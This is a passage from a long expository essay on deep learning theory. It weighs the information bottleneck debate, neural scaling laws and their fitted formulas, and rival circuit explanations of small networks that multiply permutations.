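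Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) called the theory elegant and tested it in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented in 2018. They reproduced the two phases with tanh units, but found no compression in the hidden layers with ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero and are far more common in practice. They found the same difference in larger networks and with two other ways of estimating the information.

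A single tanh unit shows why. With a weight of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give outputs of 0.46 and 0.76, which fall in different bins. With a weight of 10, both outputs are almost exactly 1 and fall in the same bin. As the weight grows, nearly all outputs end up in the two outermost bins, and the measured information drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread out as the weight grows.

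The binning matters because the true mutual information in such a network is useless for this purpose. An ordinary trained network adds no noise, so the same input always gives the same activations. With tanh units, different inputs almost always give different activations, even if only in a distant decimal place, so the exact activations identify the input. The mutual information is therefore infinite if the input is continuous, because identifying it exactly takes infinitely many digits, and stays at 12 bits throughout training if there are only 4,096 possible inputs. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the original network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a constant 12 bits. The bin size was therefore a free parameter, and the network itself did not use bins.

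Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression, and whether compression causes generalisation. When they used every training example at each step, which removes the randomness, tanh networks still compressed. Tanh networks trained on only 30 per cent of the data compressed but still overfitted. ReLU networks generalised well without compressing.

The intuition behind the theory was partly right. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, the hidden layer did lose information about the irrelevant inputs. But this happened during fitting rather than afterwards, and the layer's total information about the input rose at the same time.

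### Tishby's reply and the clustering explanation

Tishby and Schwartz-Ziv replied in the paper's public review that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck* and list 21 studies of the question. Compression appeared in six studies and not in another six, and the other nine had mixed results. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) supported Tishby in part, finding compression in networks without units that level off. But the amount of compression varied widely with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

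Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each unit could output only 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. On the original task, tanh networks compressed in the last hidden layer, but ReLU networks did not compress in any hidden layer. Exact measurement therefore does not support the general claim. In larger and more accurate networks, the measured information stayed at its maximum in almost every layer, which makes the information plane a poor tool for studying them.

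Goldfeld and colleagues gave the most convincing account of what the original experiment had measured, which was clustering. During training, inputs with the same label come to produce similar activations, so more of them share a bin and the binned information falls. To check this, they added a little noise to each hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite, and found that this information fell as the clusters tightened. The noise barely affected performance, as networks with and without it each made about 50 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. The clusters are real, but Goldfeld and colleagues found new evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

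Schwartz-Ziv later softened the claim, writing in the version of the 2017 paper reprinted in the thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that "we suspect" compression helps to avoid overfitting. Work on the theory continues, and *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) starts by accepting that ReLU networks generalised well without a compression phase. The bottleneck is also still useful as a design principle, because engineers can build noise into a network and train it to compress.

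### How the two theories fare on the six tests

Capacity theory does well on freedom, since nobody fits the bound to a network's test results. It fails the null-model test because randomising the labels removes the pattern to be learned but leaves the bound unchanged. It also predicts poorly for large networks, whose test error often keeps falling after they can fit all their training data. Its record in new domains is mixed rather than poor, because its guarantees are still informative for small model classes such as straight lines.

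The information bottleneck theory fails on freedom because its result depends on the choice of bins. The single tanh unit also works as a null model, since its measured information rises and then falls as its weight grows, even with no task and no training. Removing the randomness from training was an intervention, and the result contradicted the proposed mechanism. The theory would have looked stronger in 2017, because it had a mechanism, a close match to an ideal curve and a successful repetition on a second task. But the network for the second task also used tanh units, so the repetition could not reveal that the units were producing the effect.

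## Neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws only describe how well networks generalise, whereas capacity bounds and the information bottleneck were attempts to explain why they do. Researchers train networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula to the losses. A formula fitted to small networks can predict the loss of a much larger one, so AI companies rely on these formulas when they plan expensive training runs.

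### The standard formula

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The usual formula for the average loss on new text is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is that due to limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The formula has five free parameters: E, A, B, α and β.

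One fit to a well-known set of training runs gives E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these values, a network with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens should have a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the loss should be 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13. The typical probability the network assigns to the right token rises from about 8 per cent to 12 per cent, and it could never exceed 16 per cent. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

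### What happens without the irreducible loss

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but adding a constant bends it. Suppose the true law for the loss of a network with N weights is L = 2 + 100/N^(1/3). Networks with a million, a billion and a trillion weights then have losses of 3, 2.1 and 2.01. The slope on logarithmic axes is −0.052 between the first two points and only −0.006 between the last two.

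Leaving out E and fitting a straight line to these three points gives an exponent of 0.029, less than a tenth of the true 0.333. For a network with 10¹⁵ weights, the line also predicts a loss of 1.56, which is below the irreducible loss of 2.

Real experiments cover a narrower range, so the error is smaller but still serious. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia language models with and without E. Leaving it out roughly halved the exponent and made the squared error almost ten times as large. Subtracting E from the losses straightens the line again, but researchers have to estimate E from the same losses. For the largest networks, little loss is left above E, so a small mistake in E can greatly change the apparent exponent.

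### Two rules for model size

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to work out how to divide a computing budget C between a larger network and more data. They concluded that the best number of weights grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow as roughly C^0.5. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the network should have 29 times as many weights and train on 3.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan's rule, but ten times as many of each under Hoffmann's. Researchers often call the standard formula the Chinchilla formula, after a model that Hoffmann's group trained by its rule.

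Much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted weights. A language model begins with a table that turns each token into a vector, and Kaplan's group left this table's weights, called embedding parameters, out of N. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the effect with two-layer transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, using vectors of 64 to 2,048 numbers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table holds about 97 per cent of the smallest network's weights but only half of the largest's. Leaving it out makes the count grow about 1,000-fold from the smallest network to the largest, instead of about 60-fold.

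When Barkeshli and colleagues included the table, the best numbers of weights and tokens grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann had found. When they left it out, the exponents were 0.74 for weights and 0.39 for tokens. The exponent for weights is very close to Kaplan's, but the two should add up to about 1, so the agreement is only partial. Other researchers had attributed some of the gap to training details, such as the schedule for reducing the step size. Barkeshli and colleagues did not need to change the schedule, though they suspect it matters more in deeper networks.

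Hoffmann's fit also had a mistake. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed his group's data from its published plots and found that the published parameters fit the data poorly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) quotes Hoffmann's exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using Besiroglu's data and code, Barkeshli and colleagues got α = 0.347 and β = 0.367, the values in the example above.

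By the standard formula, the best number of weights N for a computing budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The original exponents give C^0.45, so a thousandfold increase in computing should nearly double the number of tokens per weight. The new exponents give C^0.51, and the same increase lowers the number of tokens per weight by about a sixth. The correction therefore supports Hoffmann's advice to increase weights and tokens in equal proportion, which his group had also reached by other methods.

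### Four explanations of the power law

Researchers have mostly looked for the cause of scaling laws in the data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture, and that current theory only partly explains why.

In one geometric explanation, the inputs lie on a surface with d dimensions, and the network divides the surface into N patches and learns one simple answer for each. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many, so their width falls as N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to some power of the width, it follows a power law in N, with a smaller exponent when d is larger. The explanation may suit images, but Barkeshli and colleagues point out that text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious surface of this kind.

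In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed another explanation, that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful. Suppose the k-th skill adds 1/k² to the loss until the network learns it. The unlearned skills then add a total of 0.095 after the network has learned 10 skills, 0.010 after 100, and 0.001 after 1,000. If the number of skills learned is proportional to N, this extra loss falls as 1/N. Theorists have proved that some simple systems behave like this, but nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text.

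A third possibility is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Two random directions in a layer of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if overlap causes the errors, the loss should fall as a power of m.

The last explanation begins with the statistics of language. By Zipf's law, the n-th most common word in a text appears roughly 1/n times as often as the most common one. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects Zipf's law to neural scaling laws in three steps. Zipf's law implies that the number of different words grows as a power of a text's length, which is Heaps' law. With further assumptions, the information in long passages also follows a power law, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. Limits on data, network size or computing then produce a scaling law. Each step needs its own assumptions,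 and the last relies on Hilberg's hypothesis, which has no agreed explanation.

All four explanations predict a power law, so observing a power law does not tell us which is right. We can tell them apart only if they predict different exponents or different responses to a change in the data.

### Scaling laws from random walks

Several of these explanations begin with a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether one is necessary by creating data without a power law. They connected randomly chosen pairs of 8,192 points with 53,292 lines, so that each point had about 13 neighbours. A walker then moved repeatedly to a randomly chosen neighbour. Two-layer transformers had to predict the next point in the walker's path, with each point treated as a token. Even a perfect model can only guess among the neighbours, so the irreducible loss is about ln 13, or 2.6.

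All the points come up about equally often in these walks, whereas word frequencies in a language vary enormously. Correlations between distant steps also fade exponentially, not as a power law. The transformers still followed scaling laws. The average exponent for network size was 1.03 when the amount of data was fixed, and the average exponent for data was 0.75 when the network size was fixed.

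To check the shape of these curves, Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponentials of the form a + b·e^(−cx), which have as many free parameters as a power law plus a constant. On this graph, the power law's squared error was about 7 times smaller than the exponential's when the network's size varied, and about 24 times smaller when the amount of data varied. They state that the advantage for data was a factor of 50 to 100 in all their experiments, but the average errors they list imply factors from about 6 to 390. An exponential is also easy to beat because it flattens out so quickly, and its worse fit doesn't show that the true curve is exactly a power law.

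A power law in the amount of training data, D, needs no special explanation here, because learning the graph by counting how often each step occurs in the data would also produce one. Sampling error in the counts would make the extra loss fall as 1/D. The transformers improved more slowly than that, since ten times as much data cut their extra loss by a factor of 5.6, compared with 10 for counting.

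The power law in network size is harder to explain. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that training may find good weights more easily in larger networks, or that power laws may develop in the activations even when the data have none. They also warn that a perfect training method might remove the power law, since small networks often fail because they learn badly, even though they are large enough to represent the answer.

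The random-walk results refute the claim that a scaling law must come from a power law in the data, but the statistics of language may still determine the exponents for language models. Adding power laws to the walks had mixed effects. For example, a graph in which a few points had very many neighbours produced data with power laws but gave a slightly worse fit for network size.

Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like real language. Text generated only from the frequencies of word pairs gave an exponent for network size of 0.98. Text generated by a one-layer transformer gave 0.55, and text generated by a two-layer transformer gave 0.50, the same as real text. The exponent clearly depends on the data. But a more conventional training method gave only 0.35 on real text, in an experiment that also used longer passages and larger batches, so the exponent is not a property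 of the text alone.

### Predicting an exponent in advance

A theory that calculated the exponents before anyone trained the networks would be much stronger evidence than a fit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have done this for the amount of training data. Their argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look:

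1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls as n^(−δ).
2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, so a model can learn to use tokens up to a distance of about D^(1/(2δ)).
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens known.
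4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 makes the extra loss fall as D^(−γ/(2δ)).

For example, if δ = 1 and γ = 0.3, a hundred times as much data lets the model use text from ten times as far back. That divides the extra loss by 10^0.3, or about 2, so the exponent is 0.15.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on a collection of simple children's stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained two kinds of transformer and report that the predicted exponents agreed very well with the measured ones, especially for models that could process long passages. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on both D and the number of preceding tokens. If the loss curves are rescaled using γ and δ, they should fall on top of one another, and they nearly did.

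The calculation has no parameter fitted to the scaling curve, which makes it the closest thing in this field to Bohr's derivation of the hydrogen formula, but its inputs are less independent than Bohr's. The uncertainty in step 3 cannot be measured by counting, because most long passages occur only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained transformers. Three kinds of transformer gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the theory uses some losses to predict others. It also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the tokens within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, and they have tested the theory only on fairly small collections of text.

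Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived the effect of network size in a much simpler system, a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone and represents its vocabulary with a narrow layer of fixed random vectors. They calculated how the loss depends on the layer's width, the vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. Since the random vectors never change, the result shows that a limit on representation can produce a scaling law without any contribution from the way networks train, but it does not show that this is the main cause in large language models.

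### When extra parameters are worth having

The standard formula is convenient, but it often fits less well than the alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's data with a separate curve in D for each network size. The squared error was about one-sixth of the standard formula's, though each curve had three parameters. The fitted exponents for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the standard formula uses one value for all network sizes.

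They also used a small neural network to predict the losses directly. On a random fifth of the runs, held out of the fit, its squared error was nearly half that of the standard formula. But most of these runs lay between runs used in the fit. Flexible methods are good at filling such gaps but can go badly wrong beyond the data, and companies need predictions for networks larger than any they have trained. The two methods still implied similar ways to divide a compute budget C, with the best number of weights growing as C^0.48 under one and C^0.51 under the other.

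A "broken" scaling law joins several power laws with smooth bends, and each bend adds three parameters. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several variables at once, such as network size, data and training time, and proves that with enough bends it can approximate any positive continuous curve. As with epicycles, a close fit is therefore no evidence for the formula. It has to be judged by how well it predicts training runs outside the fitted range.

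On that measure, the unified formula gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, while the standard formula and an extension of it were never best. The other three competitors were simplified versions of the unified formula that could approximate just as many curves. They usually did worse because they lacked some of its restrictions that rule out curves, such as a separate limit on performance for each scarce resource.

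Bryant and Liu added other restrictions. Their formula caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing, which they calculate from vocabulary size, and includes a term that allows a large network to overfit a small dataset. They fitted several formulas to five published collections of language-model runs, leaving out about a tenth of the runs, those that used the most computing, and then predicted the losses of the omitted runs. The table gives the typical error, with the number of free parameters in brackets. Farseer is a 2025 formula whose exponents change with network size.

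| Collection of runs | Standard (5) | Broken (9) | Farseer (9) | Bryant and Liu (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's data | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Repeated training data | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Unusually long training | 3.7% | 12.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Kaplan-style training schedule | 9.8% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Farseer's data | 2.2% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Despite its nine parameters, the broken law did worse than the standard formula every time. This does not contradict Caballero and colleagues, because Bryant and Liu fitted the law to a single combined variable, so it could not treat size and data separately. Some other errors are uncertain. Refitting Bryant and Liu's formula to resampled data gave errors from 0.5 to 9.1 per cent for the runs with unusually long training. Bryant and Liu also ran four further sets of experiments. In one of them, the standard formula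 predicted the most expensive runs better than theirs did.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, they trained networks to predict how a scene will change when a robot moves. They fitted four formulas to the errors of networks with 22 million to 2 billion weights, then used them to predict the errors of networks with 4 and 8 billion. In one of these formulas, the "second-order" law, the exponent changes with the amount of computation.

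| Formula | Prediction error, real robot | Prediction error, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard power law | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law, one bend | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law, one bend | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law did best, with only one more parameter than the standard law. However, Zholus and colleagues chose it because it performed best on the two largest network sizes, so those networks are not an independent test of it. The law also cannot hold at every scale, because its fitted values imply that more computing makes predictions worse below about 10¹⁸ operations. Their smallest training run, at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, was above that range.

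The choice of formula also affects practical decisions. For the simulated scenes, the standard law gave an irreducible error of 0.075, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. The second-order law gave 0.171, which would mean the largest networks were already close to the limit. When Zholus and colleagues then trained the networks to predict further ahead, the fitted irreducible error fell, which suggests that an error that is irreducible under one training method may be reducible under another.

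An extra parameter is worth having if it improves predictions for networks larger than any that researchers used to fit or choose the formula. Some changes will still be unpredictable. Caballero and colleagues found that, even in simulated results without noise, a formula could predict what happens after a bend only if the fitted data came close enough to the bend.

### Predicting the loss and predicting what a model can do

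Users care whether a model can answer questions or write working programs, and a lower loss does not guarantee either. Some abilities improve steadily as the loss falls, some level off, and a few get worse. Forecasters usually assume that accuracy on a task is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the loss.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 66 tasks. The logistic curves were given the true future loss, so any error came from converting loss into accuracy. The predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large on model families that had not been used for fitting as on new runs from families that had.

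Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to make the same forecasts, and it was off by only 1.99 points. Its inputs were a model's earlier accuracy on the task and the model's individual losses on 256,000 tokens. Averaging the losses seems to discard useful information, since on eight of ten groups of tasks, a version of the network given only the earlier accuracies beat one also given the average loss. However, the network has 19.5 million weights and does not explain why an ability appears.

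Zholus and colleagues found the same gap between loss and ability in their robots. The networks' prediction error fell smoothly with more computing, but on a task that required reaching around an obstacle, small networks often beat larger ones. Training the networks to predict further ahead restored a clear trend. On another task, pushing an object towards a target, no network succeeded until training reached about 10²² operations, and the smooth loss curve could not be used to predict when that would happen.

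### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see scaling laws as early evidence for their proposed science of "learning mechanics". It would describe how training changes a network as a whole, using averages over many weights and examples, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

Many theorists hold what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a practical network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one. If they are right, the term A/N^α in the standard formula is the loss added by the network's finite size. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be wrong if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get in another way.

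Deep learning theorists' best example of a law with a mechanism concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves as the weights change. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where w is a single weight and λ is the sharpness. A training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards the minimum at zero. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5 and w moves further from the minimum at each step. The boundary is λ = 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers train real networks on the whole training set at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. The law predicts a different sharpness for each step size without any fitted constant, and theorists can explain much of why the sharpness stops rising, which is more than anyone can yet say for scaling laws.

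Simon and colleagues admit that they don't know why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. They find this encouraging because many laws of physics also began as unexplained patterns in data. But the laws they list, such as Kepler's and Ohm's, all held up. They leave out patterns that failed, such as the Titius–Bode rule, which in 1801 was also a simple, unexplained formula with two successful predictions. Their list shows that an unexplained pattern can turn out to be a law, but estimating how often that happens would also require counting the failures.

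They also argue that such predictable losses strongly suggest a simple underlying explanation. The random walks weaken this argument by showing that quite different kinds of data can produce similar curves. There may be several causes, and the main one may differ between networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, are more cautious about the comparison with physics. They point out that the exponents can change with how a network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may be a product of overly restrictive fits.

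### Scaling laws on the six tests

The standard formula has fairly little freedom to fit the data, with five parameters for about 240 runs in Hoffmann's data. But researchers add freedom when they choose which of a model's weights to count, which runs to leave out and which of many published formulas to use. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted values were sensitive to the range of runs they included.

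In the null-model test, power laws fit the losses much better than exponentials do, so the scaling law is a useful description. But the good fit is weak evidence for hidden structure in language, because power laws fit about as well for random walks without that structure.

Prediction is the strongest point in favour of scaling laws. The standard formula, fitted to training runs that used less compute, predicted the loss of Hoffmann's most compute-intensive runs to within about 2 per cent. Its errors approached 10 per cent on some other collections of runs, and predictions of what a model will be able to do are much less reliable.

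Interventions are easy to carry out, but the standard formula can't predict their results. Changing the training method changed the exponent for language models and the irreducible error for robots, and in both cases researchers had to refit the formula. A tougher test of the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues would be to weaken the long-range correlations in a real text, train new networks on it, and see whether the exponent changes by the predicted amount.

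That theory is also the best candidate for a mechanism, though it covers only the effect of the amount of data. The exponent for network size in large language models is still fitted to measurements, as Balmer's constant was before Bohr derived it from his model of the atom.

The general form of the scaling law has carried over from text to images, robots and random walks, but the constants have not. Kepler's third law also has a different constant for Jupiter's moons than for the planets, but Newton's theory supplies it. For a new kind of network, researchers usually have to train another series of models to find the constants.

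## Circuits: rival explanations of the same network

A scaling law predicts a network's average loss, but not how the network reaches a particular answer. To find that out, researchers search the trained network for circuits, which are parts that carry out steps a person could follow. But several explanations can fit the same network. This has happened even with tiny networks whose task and weights are completely known.

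### What a circuit claim says

To make a circuit claim, a researcher picks out some of a network's units and connections, proposes an algorithm that they carry out, and states which activations represent which quantities in that algorithm. For example, if a network adds three numbers, a researcher might claim that one group of units computes the sum of the first two and that later units add the third.

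One way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing units, usually by fixing their outputs at zero or at an average value. If the circuit is complete, the network should still give the right answers when all other units are removed. Removing the circuit itself should lead to wrong answers if the circuit matters.

A more demanding test swaps activations between inputs. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 6 and 9, and copy the activations of the chosen units from the second run into the first. If those units hold the sum of the first two numbers, as claimed, the network should now add 10 and 3 and answer 13. If they instead hold the sum of the last two, it will add 1 and 15 and answer 16. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the answer predicted by the algorithm.

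### Permutations of three cards

The best-documented dispute about a circuit concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging things. Three cards, ABC, have six permutations. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the result depends on the order.

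Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group. Doing two operations in a row, which is called multiplying them, always gives an operation in the set. One operation changes nothing, and each can be undone. The permutations of five things form a group called S₅, which has 120 members.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Of the six permutations of the cards ABC, doing nothing and swapping the first two cards form a subgroup, because they are the two that leave the third card in place. If we do either of these and then swap the last two cards, we get ACB or BCA. These two permutations form a coset, and both put card C in the middle. The cosets made this way sort all six permutations by where C ends up. If we make the extra swap first instead, we get a different kind of coset, and these cosets sort the permutations by which card ends up last.

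A representation replaces each permutation with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. Here it is largest for the permutation that changes nothing, at 2, and is 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two rotations. A simpler representation, the sign, replaces each permutation with a single number, which is 1 for permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

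### Matrices or cosets

The networks in the dispute take two permutations from S₅ and score each of the 120 possible products. They have one hidden layer, typically with 128 units. Each unit looks up one number for the first permutation and another for the second, adds them, and replaces a negative total with zero (the ReLU function). During training, the networks first memorise their examples and only much later get the other pairs right.

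Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network multiplies representation matrices:

1. It turns the permutations a and b into matrices.
2. It multiplies these to get the matrix for the product ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes the trace of the matrix for ab combined with the reverse of c. If c is the right answer, the combination changes nothing, so the trace is as large as possible.

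The evidence for this looked strong. Nearly everything in the network's two lookup tables came from two representations of S₅, the sign representation and the standard representation, a set of 4 × 4 matrices. The traces of these two accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of the product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched the two separate inputs made no difference.

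In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with 128 networks and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the numbers each unit looks up take only a few distinct values, which sort the permutations into cosets. S₅ has 156 subgroups, so they could check every unit against all of them. Across these networks and another 100 trained on permutations of six things, more than 99.2 per cent of the units showed this sorting to some degree, most of them almost perfectly.

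Their algorithm works by elimination. Suppose a unit checks whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place p, and the second shuffle moves the card in some place q to place 5, so card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when p = q. The unit assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the value of q from the value of p. The result is zero only when p = q. Because ReLU turns negative results into zero, a second unit subtracts in the opposite order, and one of the two is active whenever card 1 is not in place 5. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

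The two algorithms are hard to distinguish by their outputs. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one, so the trace for a candidate answer is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. Both methods give the right answer a score of 4, and a candidate with two cards in the right place a score of 1. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link of this kind, and argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset algorithm just as well. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices.

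### Experiments that fitted too much

Stander and colleagues then tested their circuit by removing the units that did not sort permutations into cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. But these units were less than 1 per cent of the total, so removing them was unlikely to matter much. A more informative test used a stricter cut-off, which removed 24 of the 128 units from the median network, and its accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

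Their most striking result came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3 instead of 0. If a unit detects whether its total is zero, it should work better when negative totals also give a nonzero output. The average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix theory had given no reason to expect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these experiments on networks that add whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of remainders has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The results still followed the same pattern.

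| Change to the network | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Remainders: accuracy | Remainders: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the two lookup tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the signs of both tables | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

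The lower loss has a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of its absolute value, and in these networks the x terms nearly cancel when the units are summed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss when the network's answers are already correct. The experiments did not count against the coset theory, but they would have come out much the same if it had been false, so the theory had not passed what Mayo calls a severe test.

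### A tetrahedron and an icosahedron in the weights

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The weights contain a set of points that the representation's matrices only rearrange, just as rotating or reflecting a triangle onto itself only rearranges its corners. For permutations of four things, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. For the 60 even permutations of five things, they are the 12 corners of an icosahedron. For S₅, the group of all permutations of five things, they are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

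The solids that Kepler put between the planets had no such reason to be there. Here the task is itself symmetrical, and the points are a compact way to store its symmetry. If x and y are the inputs, the score for a candidate answer z is

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × max(0, a·(b − b′))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of points b and b′, with about one unit for each pair. The permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ measures how wrong z is, and it changes nothing if z is right. ρ is the matrix of that permutation, and a is a fixed direction. The dots mean the dot product, which is large when two arrows point the same way.

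With three cards, the points are the corners of a triangle. Suppose their heights in the direction a are 1, 0 and −1. A unit's output is how far b is above b′, or zero if b isn't above b′. Three of the pairs give positive outputs of 1, 2 and 1. The dot product of two different corners is −0.5, and the dot product of a corner with itself is 1. If z is right, b′ stays where it is, so b and b′ are different corners in all three pairs and the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. If z is wrong, its error moves some b′ onto b, which lowers the score. The five wrong answers score between −1 and 0.5.

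This explanation unites the earlier two. Chughtai and colleagues were right that each unit's weights come from a single representation, and Stander and colleagues were right that these weights sort permutations into cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that the numbers one unit looks up have both properties if and only if they are built from such a set of points. The earlier papers did not explain how the units work together.

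The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another one that uses 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain this difference. The smallest set of points has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A circuit needs one unit for every ordered pair of these points, so the standard representation needs 25 units and the other needs 100. Across all the representations, networks learn a representation more often the smaller its smallest set is.

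### Why a proof tests an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations by trying to turn each into a proof that a network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs always establishes its accuracy, and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation than this.

Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. The explanation based on points implies that the right answer wins by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program only has to run the ideal network once. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer wins by 5 in the ideal network, and no score in the real network differs from its ideal value by more than 2. At worst, the right answer's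 score is 2 lower and a wrong answer's is 2 higher, so the right answer still wins by 1.

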